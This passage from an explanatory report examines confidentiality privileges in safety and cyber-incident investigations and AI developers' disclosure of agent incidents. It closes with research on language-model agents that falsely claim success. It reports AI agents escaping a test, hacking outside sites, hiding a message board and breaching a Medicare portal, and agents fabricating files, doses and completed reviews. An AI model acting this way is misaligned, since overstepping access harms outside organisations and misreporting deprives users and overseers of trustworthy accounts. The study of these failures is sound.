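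| Remarks to colleagues | Could call the colleagues as witnesses | Could call the colleagues as witnesses |

In the United States, the compelled disciplinary interview protects her from a prosecutor more than the NTSB's safety interview does. She can refuse to answer the NTSB's questions if the answers might incriminate her, but if she answers without claiming that right, she normally loses it for those answers. A careful lawyer might therefore advise her to say little to the safety investigators. In England, she can speak openly with the least risk in the safety interview.

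The practical difference may be smaller than the legal one. Hudson quotes a US House subcommittee note from 2000 that counted some 306 accidents involving American air carriers since 1982. None had led to a criminal prosecution until the ValuJet crash of 1996. American controllers have had less formal protection, but for much of that time they had little reason to expect charges.

### The argument for privilege

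Supporters of safety privilege argue that witnesses speak more fully when their statements are privileged, that the extra facts prevent accidents, and that preventing accidents matters more than the evidence courts lose.

Much of the support for the claim about fuller accounts comes from people who run investigations. In *Weber*, the general in charge of Air Force safety investigations swore that if witnesses did not trust the promises, their testimony would often be "less than factual". Nobody contradicted his affidavit, and the companies had conceded most of the point, so the Supreme Court assumed that the statements were privileged without deciding whether they should be. The Court settled how the privilege affects a request for documents, but did not test how it affects what witnesses say.

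Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told MPs in June 2026 that there was "no doubt" safe space improves safety, and cited a century of air accident investigation (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*). Officials like her know a lot about how witnesses behave, so their opinion should carry some weight, but they also lead organisations that depend on the privilege. Flying became safer over that century for many reasons, including better engines and navigation, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the privilege contributed.

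The independent evidence, such as Denmark's, is mostly about how many reports people file. We can learn little from it about whether someone already in an interview will mention an embarrassing conversation. To test that, researchers could put controllers through a staged incident in a simulator, tell a random half that their managers will see the interview, and compare each account with the recording. Simulated discipline would be less frightening than real discipline, so a small difference would not prove that protection is useless.

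Individual cases support the claim that extra facts prevent accidents. For example, any airline could act on the report about the headset that masked a warning horn. But a fuller account may still leave out what matters most. Hudson describes a 1990 study by Trommelen at a petrochemical company, where near-miss reports mentioned hardware and design more often than the causes of actual accidents would suggest, and organisation and conflicting goals less often. The interpretation was that workers reported what they thought someone could fix, which immunity would not change.

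Someone also has to act on what investigators learn. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the review that led to the plan to abolish HSSIB found that patient safety investigations in England produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. This criticism applied to the whole system, not just HSSIB. In the *Clause 59* debate (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), an opposition MP replied that HSSIB had issued only 56 recommendations, compared with 1,400 from 30 public inquiries.

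When courts can't use statements made to safety investigators, they often lose less than it might seem, because they can question the same people again and still have the recordings and wreckage. The general's affidavit described much of what safety witnesses provide as "conjecture, speculation and opinion", which can give an investigator a useful lead but is poor evidence at a trial. Courts do lose a witness's earliest recollection, since a controller who speaks to investigators within days may not testify in a civil case for years.

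The privilege can also harm other people. When Second Lieutenant David Brockway died in a training crash in 1972, his father sued for the witness statements. A district judge ordered the Air Force to release its whole safety report, and the Air Force appealed to the Eighth Circuit (*David L. Brockway, Sr., Appellee, v. Department of the Air Force, Appellant*, 1975). After *Weber*, a parent in his position could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get confidential statements of that kind.

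A privilege can hide evidence that would help a defendant. If the controller's supervisor told safety investigators that he had asked her to cover two positions, and then denied it at her trial, she would need his earlier statement. The Air Force regulations quoted in *Weber* made an exception for courts-martial, where the accused could obtain, by court order, all statements from witnesses who testified against them.

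Nobody has measured lost convictions, withheld explanations and prevented accidents on a common scale, so deciding how far to protect statements is partly a judgment about values. Kenneth Quinn, an aviation lawyer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, rejected absolute protection while arguing for the industry: "We're not going to have immunity nor should we." The case for protection is strongest for a witness's own account of what she noticed and believed, because she could easily have kept it to herself. It is weaker for recordings, which exist whether or not she is willing to talk. The High Court drew a similar distinction in the Shoreham case.

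### False statements

A witness might seem free to lie if she is not under oath and her statement will never be used in court. For example, a controller could falsely tell investigators that a reminder switch had stuck, and no lawyer would cross-examine her about it.

Legal protection for a statement rarely includes permission to lie. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal investigator is a federal crime, whether or not the speaker is under oath. *Garrity* does not protect lies either. In *LaChance v. Erickson* (1998), the Supreme Court held that federal agencies may discipline employees for lying when questioned about misconduct. England's Health and Care Act makes it an offence to give HSSIB information that one knows or suspects to be false or misleading in an important respect.

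Privilege also removes much of the reason for lying. If the controller can't lose her licence for telling the truth, she gains less by inventing a faulty switch. She may still want to protect a friend or avoid looking careless, so investigators have to check her account against the switch and the recordings, as they would any other account.

These replies don't fully deal with a witness who tells different stories to different inquiries. Hoover had a financial interest in how the court explained his injuries. Nothing in the Supreme Court's opinion suggests that he gave inconsistent accounts, but if he had, the privilege would have kept the companies from showing the jury what he first said. They could have questioned him under oath, but without the document most likely to expose the inconsistency. A judge could address this by reading the protected statement privately and releasing it only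 if it clearly contradicted the testimony.

People sincerely misremember events in their own favour, and a prosecutor who compares such an account with a recording may mistake it for a lie. If harsher enforcement against false statements made witnesses fear this, they would have a reason to stay vague even under a privilege.

### When a court overrides the promise

Almost every protection described here lets a judge order disclosure in some cases. With the numbers used earlier in the reporting inequality, the controller mentions a fact that nobody else could discover only if she thinks the chance of someone using it against her is below 5%. She would still mention the conversation if she knew that judges released one statement in 50, but she would leave it out if one well-publicised release led her to guess one in ten.

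The closest real example is the fall in Danish reporting after the disclosures of 1997. But freedom-of-information law opened reports in general, whereas a judge applying a balancing test releases one record for one case and explains why. Witnesses might accept a judge's decision more easily, especially if investigators had told them beforehand that it could happen. An investigator who promises complete secrecy may get a fuller interview that day, but if a court orders its release, witnesses may be less willing to talk to every later investigator.

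Staff can also lose trust without any court order. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that, while the plan to merge HSSIB with the CQC was still under consideration, patient safety managers doubted that staff would keep trusting safe space, even though ministers had promised to keep it. After a merger, a nurse deciding what to tell an investigator would know that the investigator worked for the regulator, even though she is unlikely to have read the exceptions in the Act.

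## When legal protection hides what a company knows

After the runway incident, the controller's employer might ask a law firm to investigate. She might tell the firm's lawyer that she was talking about shifts when she forgot the vehicle. Legal professional privilege, which Americans call attorney-client privilege, protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, so it would normally keep that conversation out of court. But the client here is her employer, and if it later decides to blame her, it can give up the privilege and hand her words to a regulator or a prosecutor. She can't prevent it.

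Safety privilege protects witnesses so that investigators can find out what went wrong and warn everyone else, while legal professional privilege protects clients so that they can get advice and defend themselves. The employer has no general duty to publish what its lawyers find, so staff at another airport with the same badly placed reminder switch may never learn of the danger.

The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A claimant's lawyer can still ask the controller under oath whether she was talking to a colleague. But he may not get the document in which an expert has already assembled the facts and explained the cause.

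### Lawyers in charge of the investigation

Some of the best evidence on how this affects investigations comes from cyberattacks. A company that has been hacked usually hires a forensic firm to examine its computers and logs and find out how the hackers got in. A lawyer now often chooses and directs that firm. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

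Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what difference this makes. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of the insurers' lists of approved lawyers in an earlier study, and spoke to lawyers from 70% of these firms. Because people were uncomfortable being recorded, one researcher took notes throughout instead. They later sent their findings to the participants to check.

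The lawyers were trying to satisfy two American rules. The first, attorney-client privilege, can extend to a forensic firm if a lawyer needs its help to give legal advice. The second, work-product protection, covers documents prepared because someone expects a lawsuit. Many courts ask whether the document would have been written in much the same form if no lawsuit had been expected. That test is hard for a report on a cyberattack to pass, because a company would want to know how the hackers got in even if nobody sued.

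### Three rulings and what lawyers learned from them

In 2019 a breach at the bank Capital One exposed the personal data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering it, the bank hired a law firm, and together they engaged the forensic firm Mandiant to work under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it. The court thought business needs had driven the work, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and had shared the report with its board and dozens of technical employees.

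Clark Hill, itself a law firm, lost a similar argument in 2021. Its forensic report recommended security improvements, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The judge decided that Clark Hill had really wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

Later that year a Pennsylvania court ruled against Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. The contract with the forensic firm suggested that Rutter's did not yet know whether anyone had broken in, so the court did not accept that the company had been preparing mainly for a lawsuit.

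The table sets features that the courts noted beside practices that lawyers described to Schwarcz and colleagues.

| Feature the court noted | Case | Practice that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| The forensic firm already worked for the company | Capital One | Hire a firm that is new to the company's network |
| Many employees received the report | Capital One | Limit findings to a few decision-makers |
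| The report recommended repairs | Clark Hill | Give recommendations orally, or leave them out |
| The company paid the forensic firm directly | Rutter's | Pay through the law firm |
| The forensic firm worked closely with IT staff | Rutter's | Have a lawyer join any call about findings |

Each practice makes sense for the company's defence but can make the investigation worse. A new forensic firm has to learn the network while the intruder may still be inside it. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that evidence could disappear while requests went back and forth through lawyers.

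Following the table doesn't guarantee protection either. In 2021 a Maryland court treated a report IBM wrote for the Marriott hotel chain as privileged, even though it contained recommendations and IBM had worked for Marriott for years. When lawyers can't predict how a court will rule, the safest choice is to have no written report. One lawyer said it is easier to tell claimants, "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

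All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage a written report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer estimated that the share of cases producing a written report fell from 75% before the Capital One ruling to at most 25% after it. The ruling gave one group of customers a detailed report, but it probably left later claimants with fewer reports to request.

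### What goes missing

Several lawyers said they were unlikely to ask for a report if the company's security had been very poor, and more likely to ask for one if hackers had got past strong defences. The reports that exist therefore over-represent well-defended companies that had bad luck.

The reports that lawyers do allow can be vague in the same way as an operator's account. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. Another had learned never to comment on a client's security in writing, even if a password was as weak as "passw0rd".

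Written recommendations create a legal risk for a company. Suppose a report lists nine repairs and the company makes three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, a claimant can use the report to show negligence. But without a written list, the company's IT manager finds it harder to get a budget for the repairs, and the manager's successor may not know what the investigators advised. Some advice is also impractical to give orally, and one investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 network addresses that a company needs to block.

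Outsiders learn even less. Insurers pay for many of these investigations and could use the findings to advise other customers, but they almost never received anything in writing. One broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them take photographs.

These interviews are good evidence that the practices exist, because the lawyers were describing their own conduct. They are weaker evidence of how common the practices are across the industry, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. The study also did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks later. Forensic firms have their own interest in long reports, since recommendations can help them sell more services, and several lawyers complained of boilerplate lists of recommendations that had little to do with the incident.

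Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods dropped an early concern that companies might avoid security audits because a court could later make them hand over the results. They had raised it in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022), but the completed interviews gave it little support. Although lawyers sometimes toned down an audit, most interviewees thought the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk.

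### A privilege that starts with the incident

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would keep a company's response to a cyberattack out of later lawsuits, whether or not lawyers were involved. It would cover messages among the company's technical staff, and the company would not lose it by showing a report to an insurer, an auditor or a regulator. It would not cover anything written before the attack.

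They also suggest a rule of evidence based on one for physical accidents. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, American courts generally won't let the injured person use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. A similar rule would let a company fix its network without the repair counting against it.

These changes alone would make it harder for customers to hold a careless company to account, so the proposal pairs them with a duty to disclose evidence. A modest version would extend existing reporting duties to all severe attacks. A more ambitious version would require companies to preserve server logs, copies of disks and other evidence, and allow claimants to obtain it. Similarly, the payment card industry already requires a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results.

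This resembles the division that makes most sense for safety privilege, which is to protect people's explanations but allow access to the recordings. But the new privilege would protect the company, not the employee. It would not stop an employer from disciplining an engineer for an error the engineer had admitted to the forensic firm.

### The lawyers' reply

Lawyers who do this work deny that they are hiding facts. *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, which the law firm Morrison Foerster republished in January 2026, argues that people speak candidly when privilege protects them, and that claimants and regulators take candid remarks out of context. *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, from the law firm Shumaker, makes the same argument and recommends two separate investigations, one to help the company restore its systems, which could include technical recommendations,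 and one to help its lawyers assess the legal risk.

Lawyers have reason to worry about early remarks. One told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who assumed that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that machine. A claimant could do a lot of damage with an email containing that mistaken theory.

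But the same guidance weakens the claim about candour. Morrison Foerster advises companies to warn staff that anything in writing may come out in a lawsuit and that they should avoid speculation. Staff who follow this advice will keep wrong guesses out of the record, but perhaps also guesses that would have led investigators to the cause. Running two investigations would help if companies paid for both. But Schwarcz and colleagues found no one who recommended this as a way to protect confidentiality, and the lawyers they asked thought it too expensive.

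More recent rulings have given companies further reason for caution. In 2023 a New Jersey court held that a company that had disclosed a short forensic report had also lost protection for the full one. In a 2024 case about a breach at Samsung, the court ordered the release of technical findings but protected a memorandum containing the lawyers' thinking, which may be the least useful of these documents to an engineer.

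### AI developers as witnesses to their own incidents

Companies that build AI agents face similar choices when an agent does something they did not intend. The developer usually has the logs and the people who can interpret them, so outsiders may depend on its account. Three incidents involving OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, came to light in different ways in 2026.

In July OpenAI announced on its website that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. By the end of the month it had disclosed that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In a technical report in August, OpenAI reported that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might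 be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Other developers can use that kind of lesson, and parts of the account were unflattering to OpenAI. It disclosed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled an incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. OpenAI also said that it had not understood at the time what the board and the internet access meant for containing its agents, and that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

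Outside researchers made the second incident public on 4 September, when they published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German software wiki. They had reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. It said the industry had no clear standard for this, but did not immediately explain why it had waited, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

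The third incident is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the sequence:

- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieves public and non-public data.
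- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of old training and test runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the email.
- **15 September:** They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it.

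OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 of those days came after it had recorded the incident. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations (*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age). He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). Neither explanation concerns legal risk, so the case is not evidence that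 privilege or fear of a lawsuit caused the delay.

The case shows how an account can lose detail as it is passed up to a minister. OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister responsible stated that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". The government agency's head of information security also wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

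Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. In the reporting inequality, *p* was low, but OpenAI reported anyway. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and changed its policy so that it would notify people before it fully understood what had happened. It told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

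### A duty to disclose

A legislature could also penalise companies that don't disclose incidents, instead of protecting those that do. In October Australia's government was considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told an inquiry that it would welcome the requirement. Australia may introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

California already had such a law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases where a model deceives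 its own developer can also count. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so a similar law in Australia might not have required a report. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, which it defines mainly in terms of serious harm, such as death or major disruption to critical infrastructure.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident encourages prompt reports, but it can discourage the company from looking for incidents. Suppose that disclosing an incident recorded in old logs would cost a developer $20 million, while having outsiders expose it would cost $150 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, leaving the logs unread has an expected cost of $15 million. A developer that finds the incident must disclose it and lose $20 million, so it gains from looking only if fixing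 the problem is worth more than $5 million plus the cost of the search. Heavier penalties for hiding known incidents don't change this, because a developer that never looked didn't know about the incident. A law could address this by requiring developers to keep and review logs, or by reducing penalties for incidents they find themselves.

OpenAI reviewed around 50 petabytes of data on past agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It did so after the Hugging Face incident had drawn worldwide attention, so we can't infer from this review how hard a developer would search in an ordinary year.

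Disclosure laws can also affect what investigators write. In a 2025 case involving the mortgage company Lakeview, a Florida court held that a report prepared mainly to comply with regulations was not privileged. A cautious lawyer might respond by keeping the compulsory report short and giving the full explanation orally. A law could discourage this by specifying what the report must contain. Under the 2022 American reporting law for critical infrastructure, a report should describe the weaknesses that attackers exploited and the defences in place, and a company does not waive privilege by reporting.

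Britain's proposed duty of candour is broader. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill followed a long campaign by families of the 97 people who died as a result of the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium, which police blamed on the fans. As the government introduced it in September 2025, the bill required public authorities and officials to assist inquiries and inquests candidly. Intentionally or recklessly failing to do so would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The duty would apply more readily to a British agency like Services Australia than to a private developer like OpenAI.

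This duty does little to make an authority investigate before an inquiry begins. Once one has begun, the duty makes withholding an existing damaging report much riskier. An official worried about this might decide not to commission the report, much as lawyers did after Capital One. But the duty also covers what officials know, so they could not escape it just by keeping their findings out of writing.

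Requiring companies to hand over raw evidence would limit such tactics, but the volume of AI developers' records is a serious obstacle. OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors to help its models search its 50 petabytes of records. A regulator that received the same records would probably need similar resources, or would have to rely on the developer's models to find out what they contained.

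## Language models that report success after failing

A regulator that used language models to search a developer's records would depend on the models' final summaries. Ordinary users who give an agent a long task also depend on its summary, because few of them read the log. A false success, meaning a claim of success that the evidence contradicts, could mislead both the regulator and these users.

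### Ignorance, invention and concealment

Suppose an airport asks an agent to read 60 runway inspection reports and count those that mention debris. The agent replies, "I checked all 60 reports, and nine mention debris." In fact it has not read all 60. The reply could have come about in several ways:

- Ignorance of the failure: the agent's file-reading tool returned only the first 30 reports, with nothing to mark the output as incomplete, and nine of them mentioned debris.
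- Invention to fill a gap: the tool returned an error message and no reports, and the model, asked for a number, produced a plausible one.
- Deliberate concealment: the tool returned 30 reports and a warning that the rest were missing. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user would reject a partial count, then left the warning out of its reply.

A false report of success can read the same to the user whether it comes from ignorance, invention or concealment. Someone with the log can usually identify ignorance by checking whether an error or warning reached the model. It is harder to distinguish invention from concealment, the only one of the three that resembles a lie, because a model can leave out a warning without writing down a reason, and any reason it does write may not be the real one.

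Researchers don't always distinguish false reports from intentional deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors, but applies it to any run in which the final report indicates success and the full log indicates failure. That would include runs in which the agent had received no sign of the failure, so the results are better evidence of false reports than of an intention to deceive.

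### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses 9,876 recorded conversations from a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In them, agents from eight model families dealt with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. After each conversation, a program compared the final state of the system with the state the task required. For example, an agent might have told a customer that it had refunded $686 when the database held no such refund.

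The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks. Advani sorted their final messages with text patterns, treating phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest report of failure | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear | 17% | 24% | 18% |

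The paper's introduction gives a range of 44–52% for the airline and retail tasks. A person checked 200 of the messages and found that the patterns had sorted 91.5% of them correctly. Rates varied by model family, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

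In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. Advani suggests that this independent check may reduce false successes, but doesn't treat the difference as proof of a cause, because it rests on a single set of tasks with 15 false successes. The text patterns may also have missed some telecom cases, because several of them match mentions of refunds, bookings and orders. But even if every unclear telecom message were a false success, the share would be only 21%, so missed cases can't explain the whole difference.

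Customers don't know which tasks failed, so the relevant figure for them is the share of success claims that are false. The agents completed 8,146 tasks and falsely claimed success on 616 others. If they claimed success after every completed task, about 7% of their success claims were false.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

Claims of success can be much less reliable in longer work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The tools worked, each model could take in all the files in a set at once, and the researchers asked it to explain the scope of its review. They counted a file as covered if the model had seen even one line unique to that file.

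Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed to have reviewed everything, in 27.5% they did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and covered every file in only 366, so at least 53% of their claims of a complete review were false.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had covered every file missed 32.4%. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so their rates describe demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to every task.

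Reports from ordinary programming work contain similar errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

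One of those agents added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The new code didn't create them, because it discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all the instructions began with one. Nothing suggests that the agent was hiding the fault, but it claimed that the repair worked without confirming it.

Users are more likely to challenge a repair that doesn't work than a report that is too modest, so the 69% may exaggerate how often errors favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, avoids this problem because its researchers checked the final reports against the logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. All the errors favoured the agent, though the numbers are small.

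### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues tested what agents report when they can't do a task as asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and built an obstacle into each task. They removed any wording that explicitly pressured the agent or warned it against making things up. An agent that guessed still counted as honest if it disclosed the guess.

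| Obstacle | Runs in which the agent hid the problem (average) | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The file did not exist online | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

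When the file they were asked to download did not exist, agents made one up and presented it as the download in 45% of runs on average. The exception was GPT-5, which always labeled such files as synthetic, but GPT-5 also graded every model's answers, including its own. In another task, an agent searched for the dose of a blood-thinning drug and recorded "Dose found: None" in its log. It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ignorance can't explain that answer, because the agent had already logged the failed search.

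The instructions were partly to blame. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models, the share of runs that hid the problem fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Users who demand an answer with no explanation are therefore more likely to get a false one, but the format does not fully explain the behaviour.

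A clear error message can make a model much less likely to answer dishonestly after a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up private values, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers in 172 attempts. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. That figure probably overstates how many users the model would mislead, because the researchers also counted as dishonest any answers that merely repeated an unusable value, and a user who is told that her balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something has gone wrong.

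Agents are more likely to report a wrong answer when a fault leaves them with plausible but incomplete data than when it denies them access to a file. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a run in which a tool returned half the rows of a table and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. The study covered 2,100 runs with four agents and nine kinds of fault. Agents asserted wrong or unsupported answers in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system denied them access to a file. In the denied-access runs, they reported the failure 78.1% of the time.

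In 91% of the runs where agents received partial or garbled data, they repeated the request at most once. This suggests that they had treated the data as good, which fits ignorance of the fault better than concealment of it. But the kind of fault accounted for only about 6% of the variation in false answers between runs, and the choice of model for about 4%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

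Models don't always report failures honestly, even when they receive an error message. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), human labellers found false success in 22.8% of the answers six models gave after tool failures under ordinary instructions. Many of the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tasks also returned error messages, yet most agents hid the problem. One likely reason these results differ from Sethi and colleagues' is that a model can't convincingly guess a stranger's account balance, but it can pick an option from a list or answer a medical question from general knowledge. Error messages may be most likely to lead to honest reports when the model has no plausible substitute for the missing answer.

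### How models rate their own work

Agents often check their work before they report on it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge an action more favourably when it appears in the conversation as their own. They asked ten models to rate things such as the correctness of a code repair or the risk of sending an email. The action appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own output.

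In a test on code repairs, the researchers measured how well models' ratings separated working repairs from failing ones. When a repair came in a user's message, a randomly chosen working repair had a 0.99 probability of scoring higher than a failing one. This fell to 0.92 when the repair appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Scores rose most for failing repairs. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

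The bias was strongest when models rated work they had just produced, and often weak or absent when the work came from another model. It did not appear for every model in every test. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in a long working session is unknown.

### Why models over-claim

Researchers can change a tool's output or the wording of a request much more easily than how a company trained its model, so the evidence is best for causes of false reports in the input. Sethi and colleagues varied whether the tool signalled its failure, Kaynar and colleagues varied the kind of fault, and Guo and colleagues varied the required format. All three affected how often models gave false reports.

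A cause in training is that raters or automatic graders may reward answers that look complete. Suppose a grader gives 10 points for a finished task, 4 for an honest report that part of it is missing, and 0 for a false claim of success that it detects. If it detects a share *d* of false claims, the average score for a false claim is

10(1 − *d*)

which is more than 4 whenever *d* is below 0.6. Training would then make false claims more common unless the grader caught at least 60% of them. The chance of detection plays the same part here as the chance of discovery does for a controller deciding whether to report. The difference is that the model doesn't have to estimate it, because training adjusts the model according to the scores its answers actually received.

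Some automatic graders would fall far short of 60%. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. When the best model was allowed to flag 10% of conversations for human review, it caught only 13% of the false successes. A much simpler program that used word frequencies caught 72%. Three judges that Advani examined more closely tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of completion, whatever had happened. Giving judges the full task specification did not solve the problem.

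Newer models can do better at finding unfaithful claims when they have the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra real work reports with the records behind them and asked it to find such claims. It scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. A developer that used such a grader would put less pressure on its models to over-claim than one whose grader saw only the final message.

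These experiments show what a grader would reward, but the closest thing to direct evidence of what companies' graders did reward comes from developers. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model its developers trained to predict what tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

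Smyth and colleagues also suggest an explanation that doesn't require a careless grader. If the training tasks were easy enough, the model may always have done the work it claimed to have done. Training would then not have taught it to distinguish finishing a task from saying it had finished. On harder or more tedious tasks, the work takes much more effort, but saying it is done remains easy. They did not test either explanation.

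The text models first learn from may also contribute. People probably publish far more finished work than accounts of problems such as a failed download, so a model may have seen few examples of a task that ends with someone admitting failure. These studies did not test this explanation, because they did not compare models trained on different text.

### Why a false report need not show fear

Operators and models both seem less likely to give a false account, or none at all, when other people can check. Many operators admit that they report an incident only when someone else might disclose it, and the agents in Advani's study falsely claimed success least often where the customer could check. The evidence is limited to operators' descriptions of themselves and, for models, one set of telecom tasks.

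The mechanism may also differ between people and models. A controller who expects a pilot to report her becomes more open because she foresees the consequences of being caught. When a telecom customer replies that his phone still has no signal, the model reads this evidence of the failure before writing its next message. This could prevent a false report of success even if the model did not anticipate a check.

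These results can be explained without assuming that the agents were afraid. Smyth and colleagues didn't threaten the agents or tell them to hide anything, and the agents still wrote misleading reports after most incomplete reviews. A habit rewarded in training would produce the same reports whether or not the model represented any future penalty.

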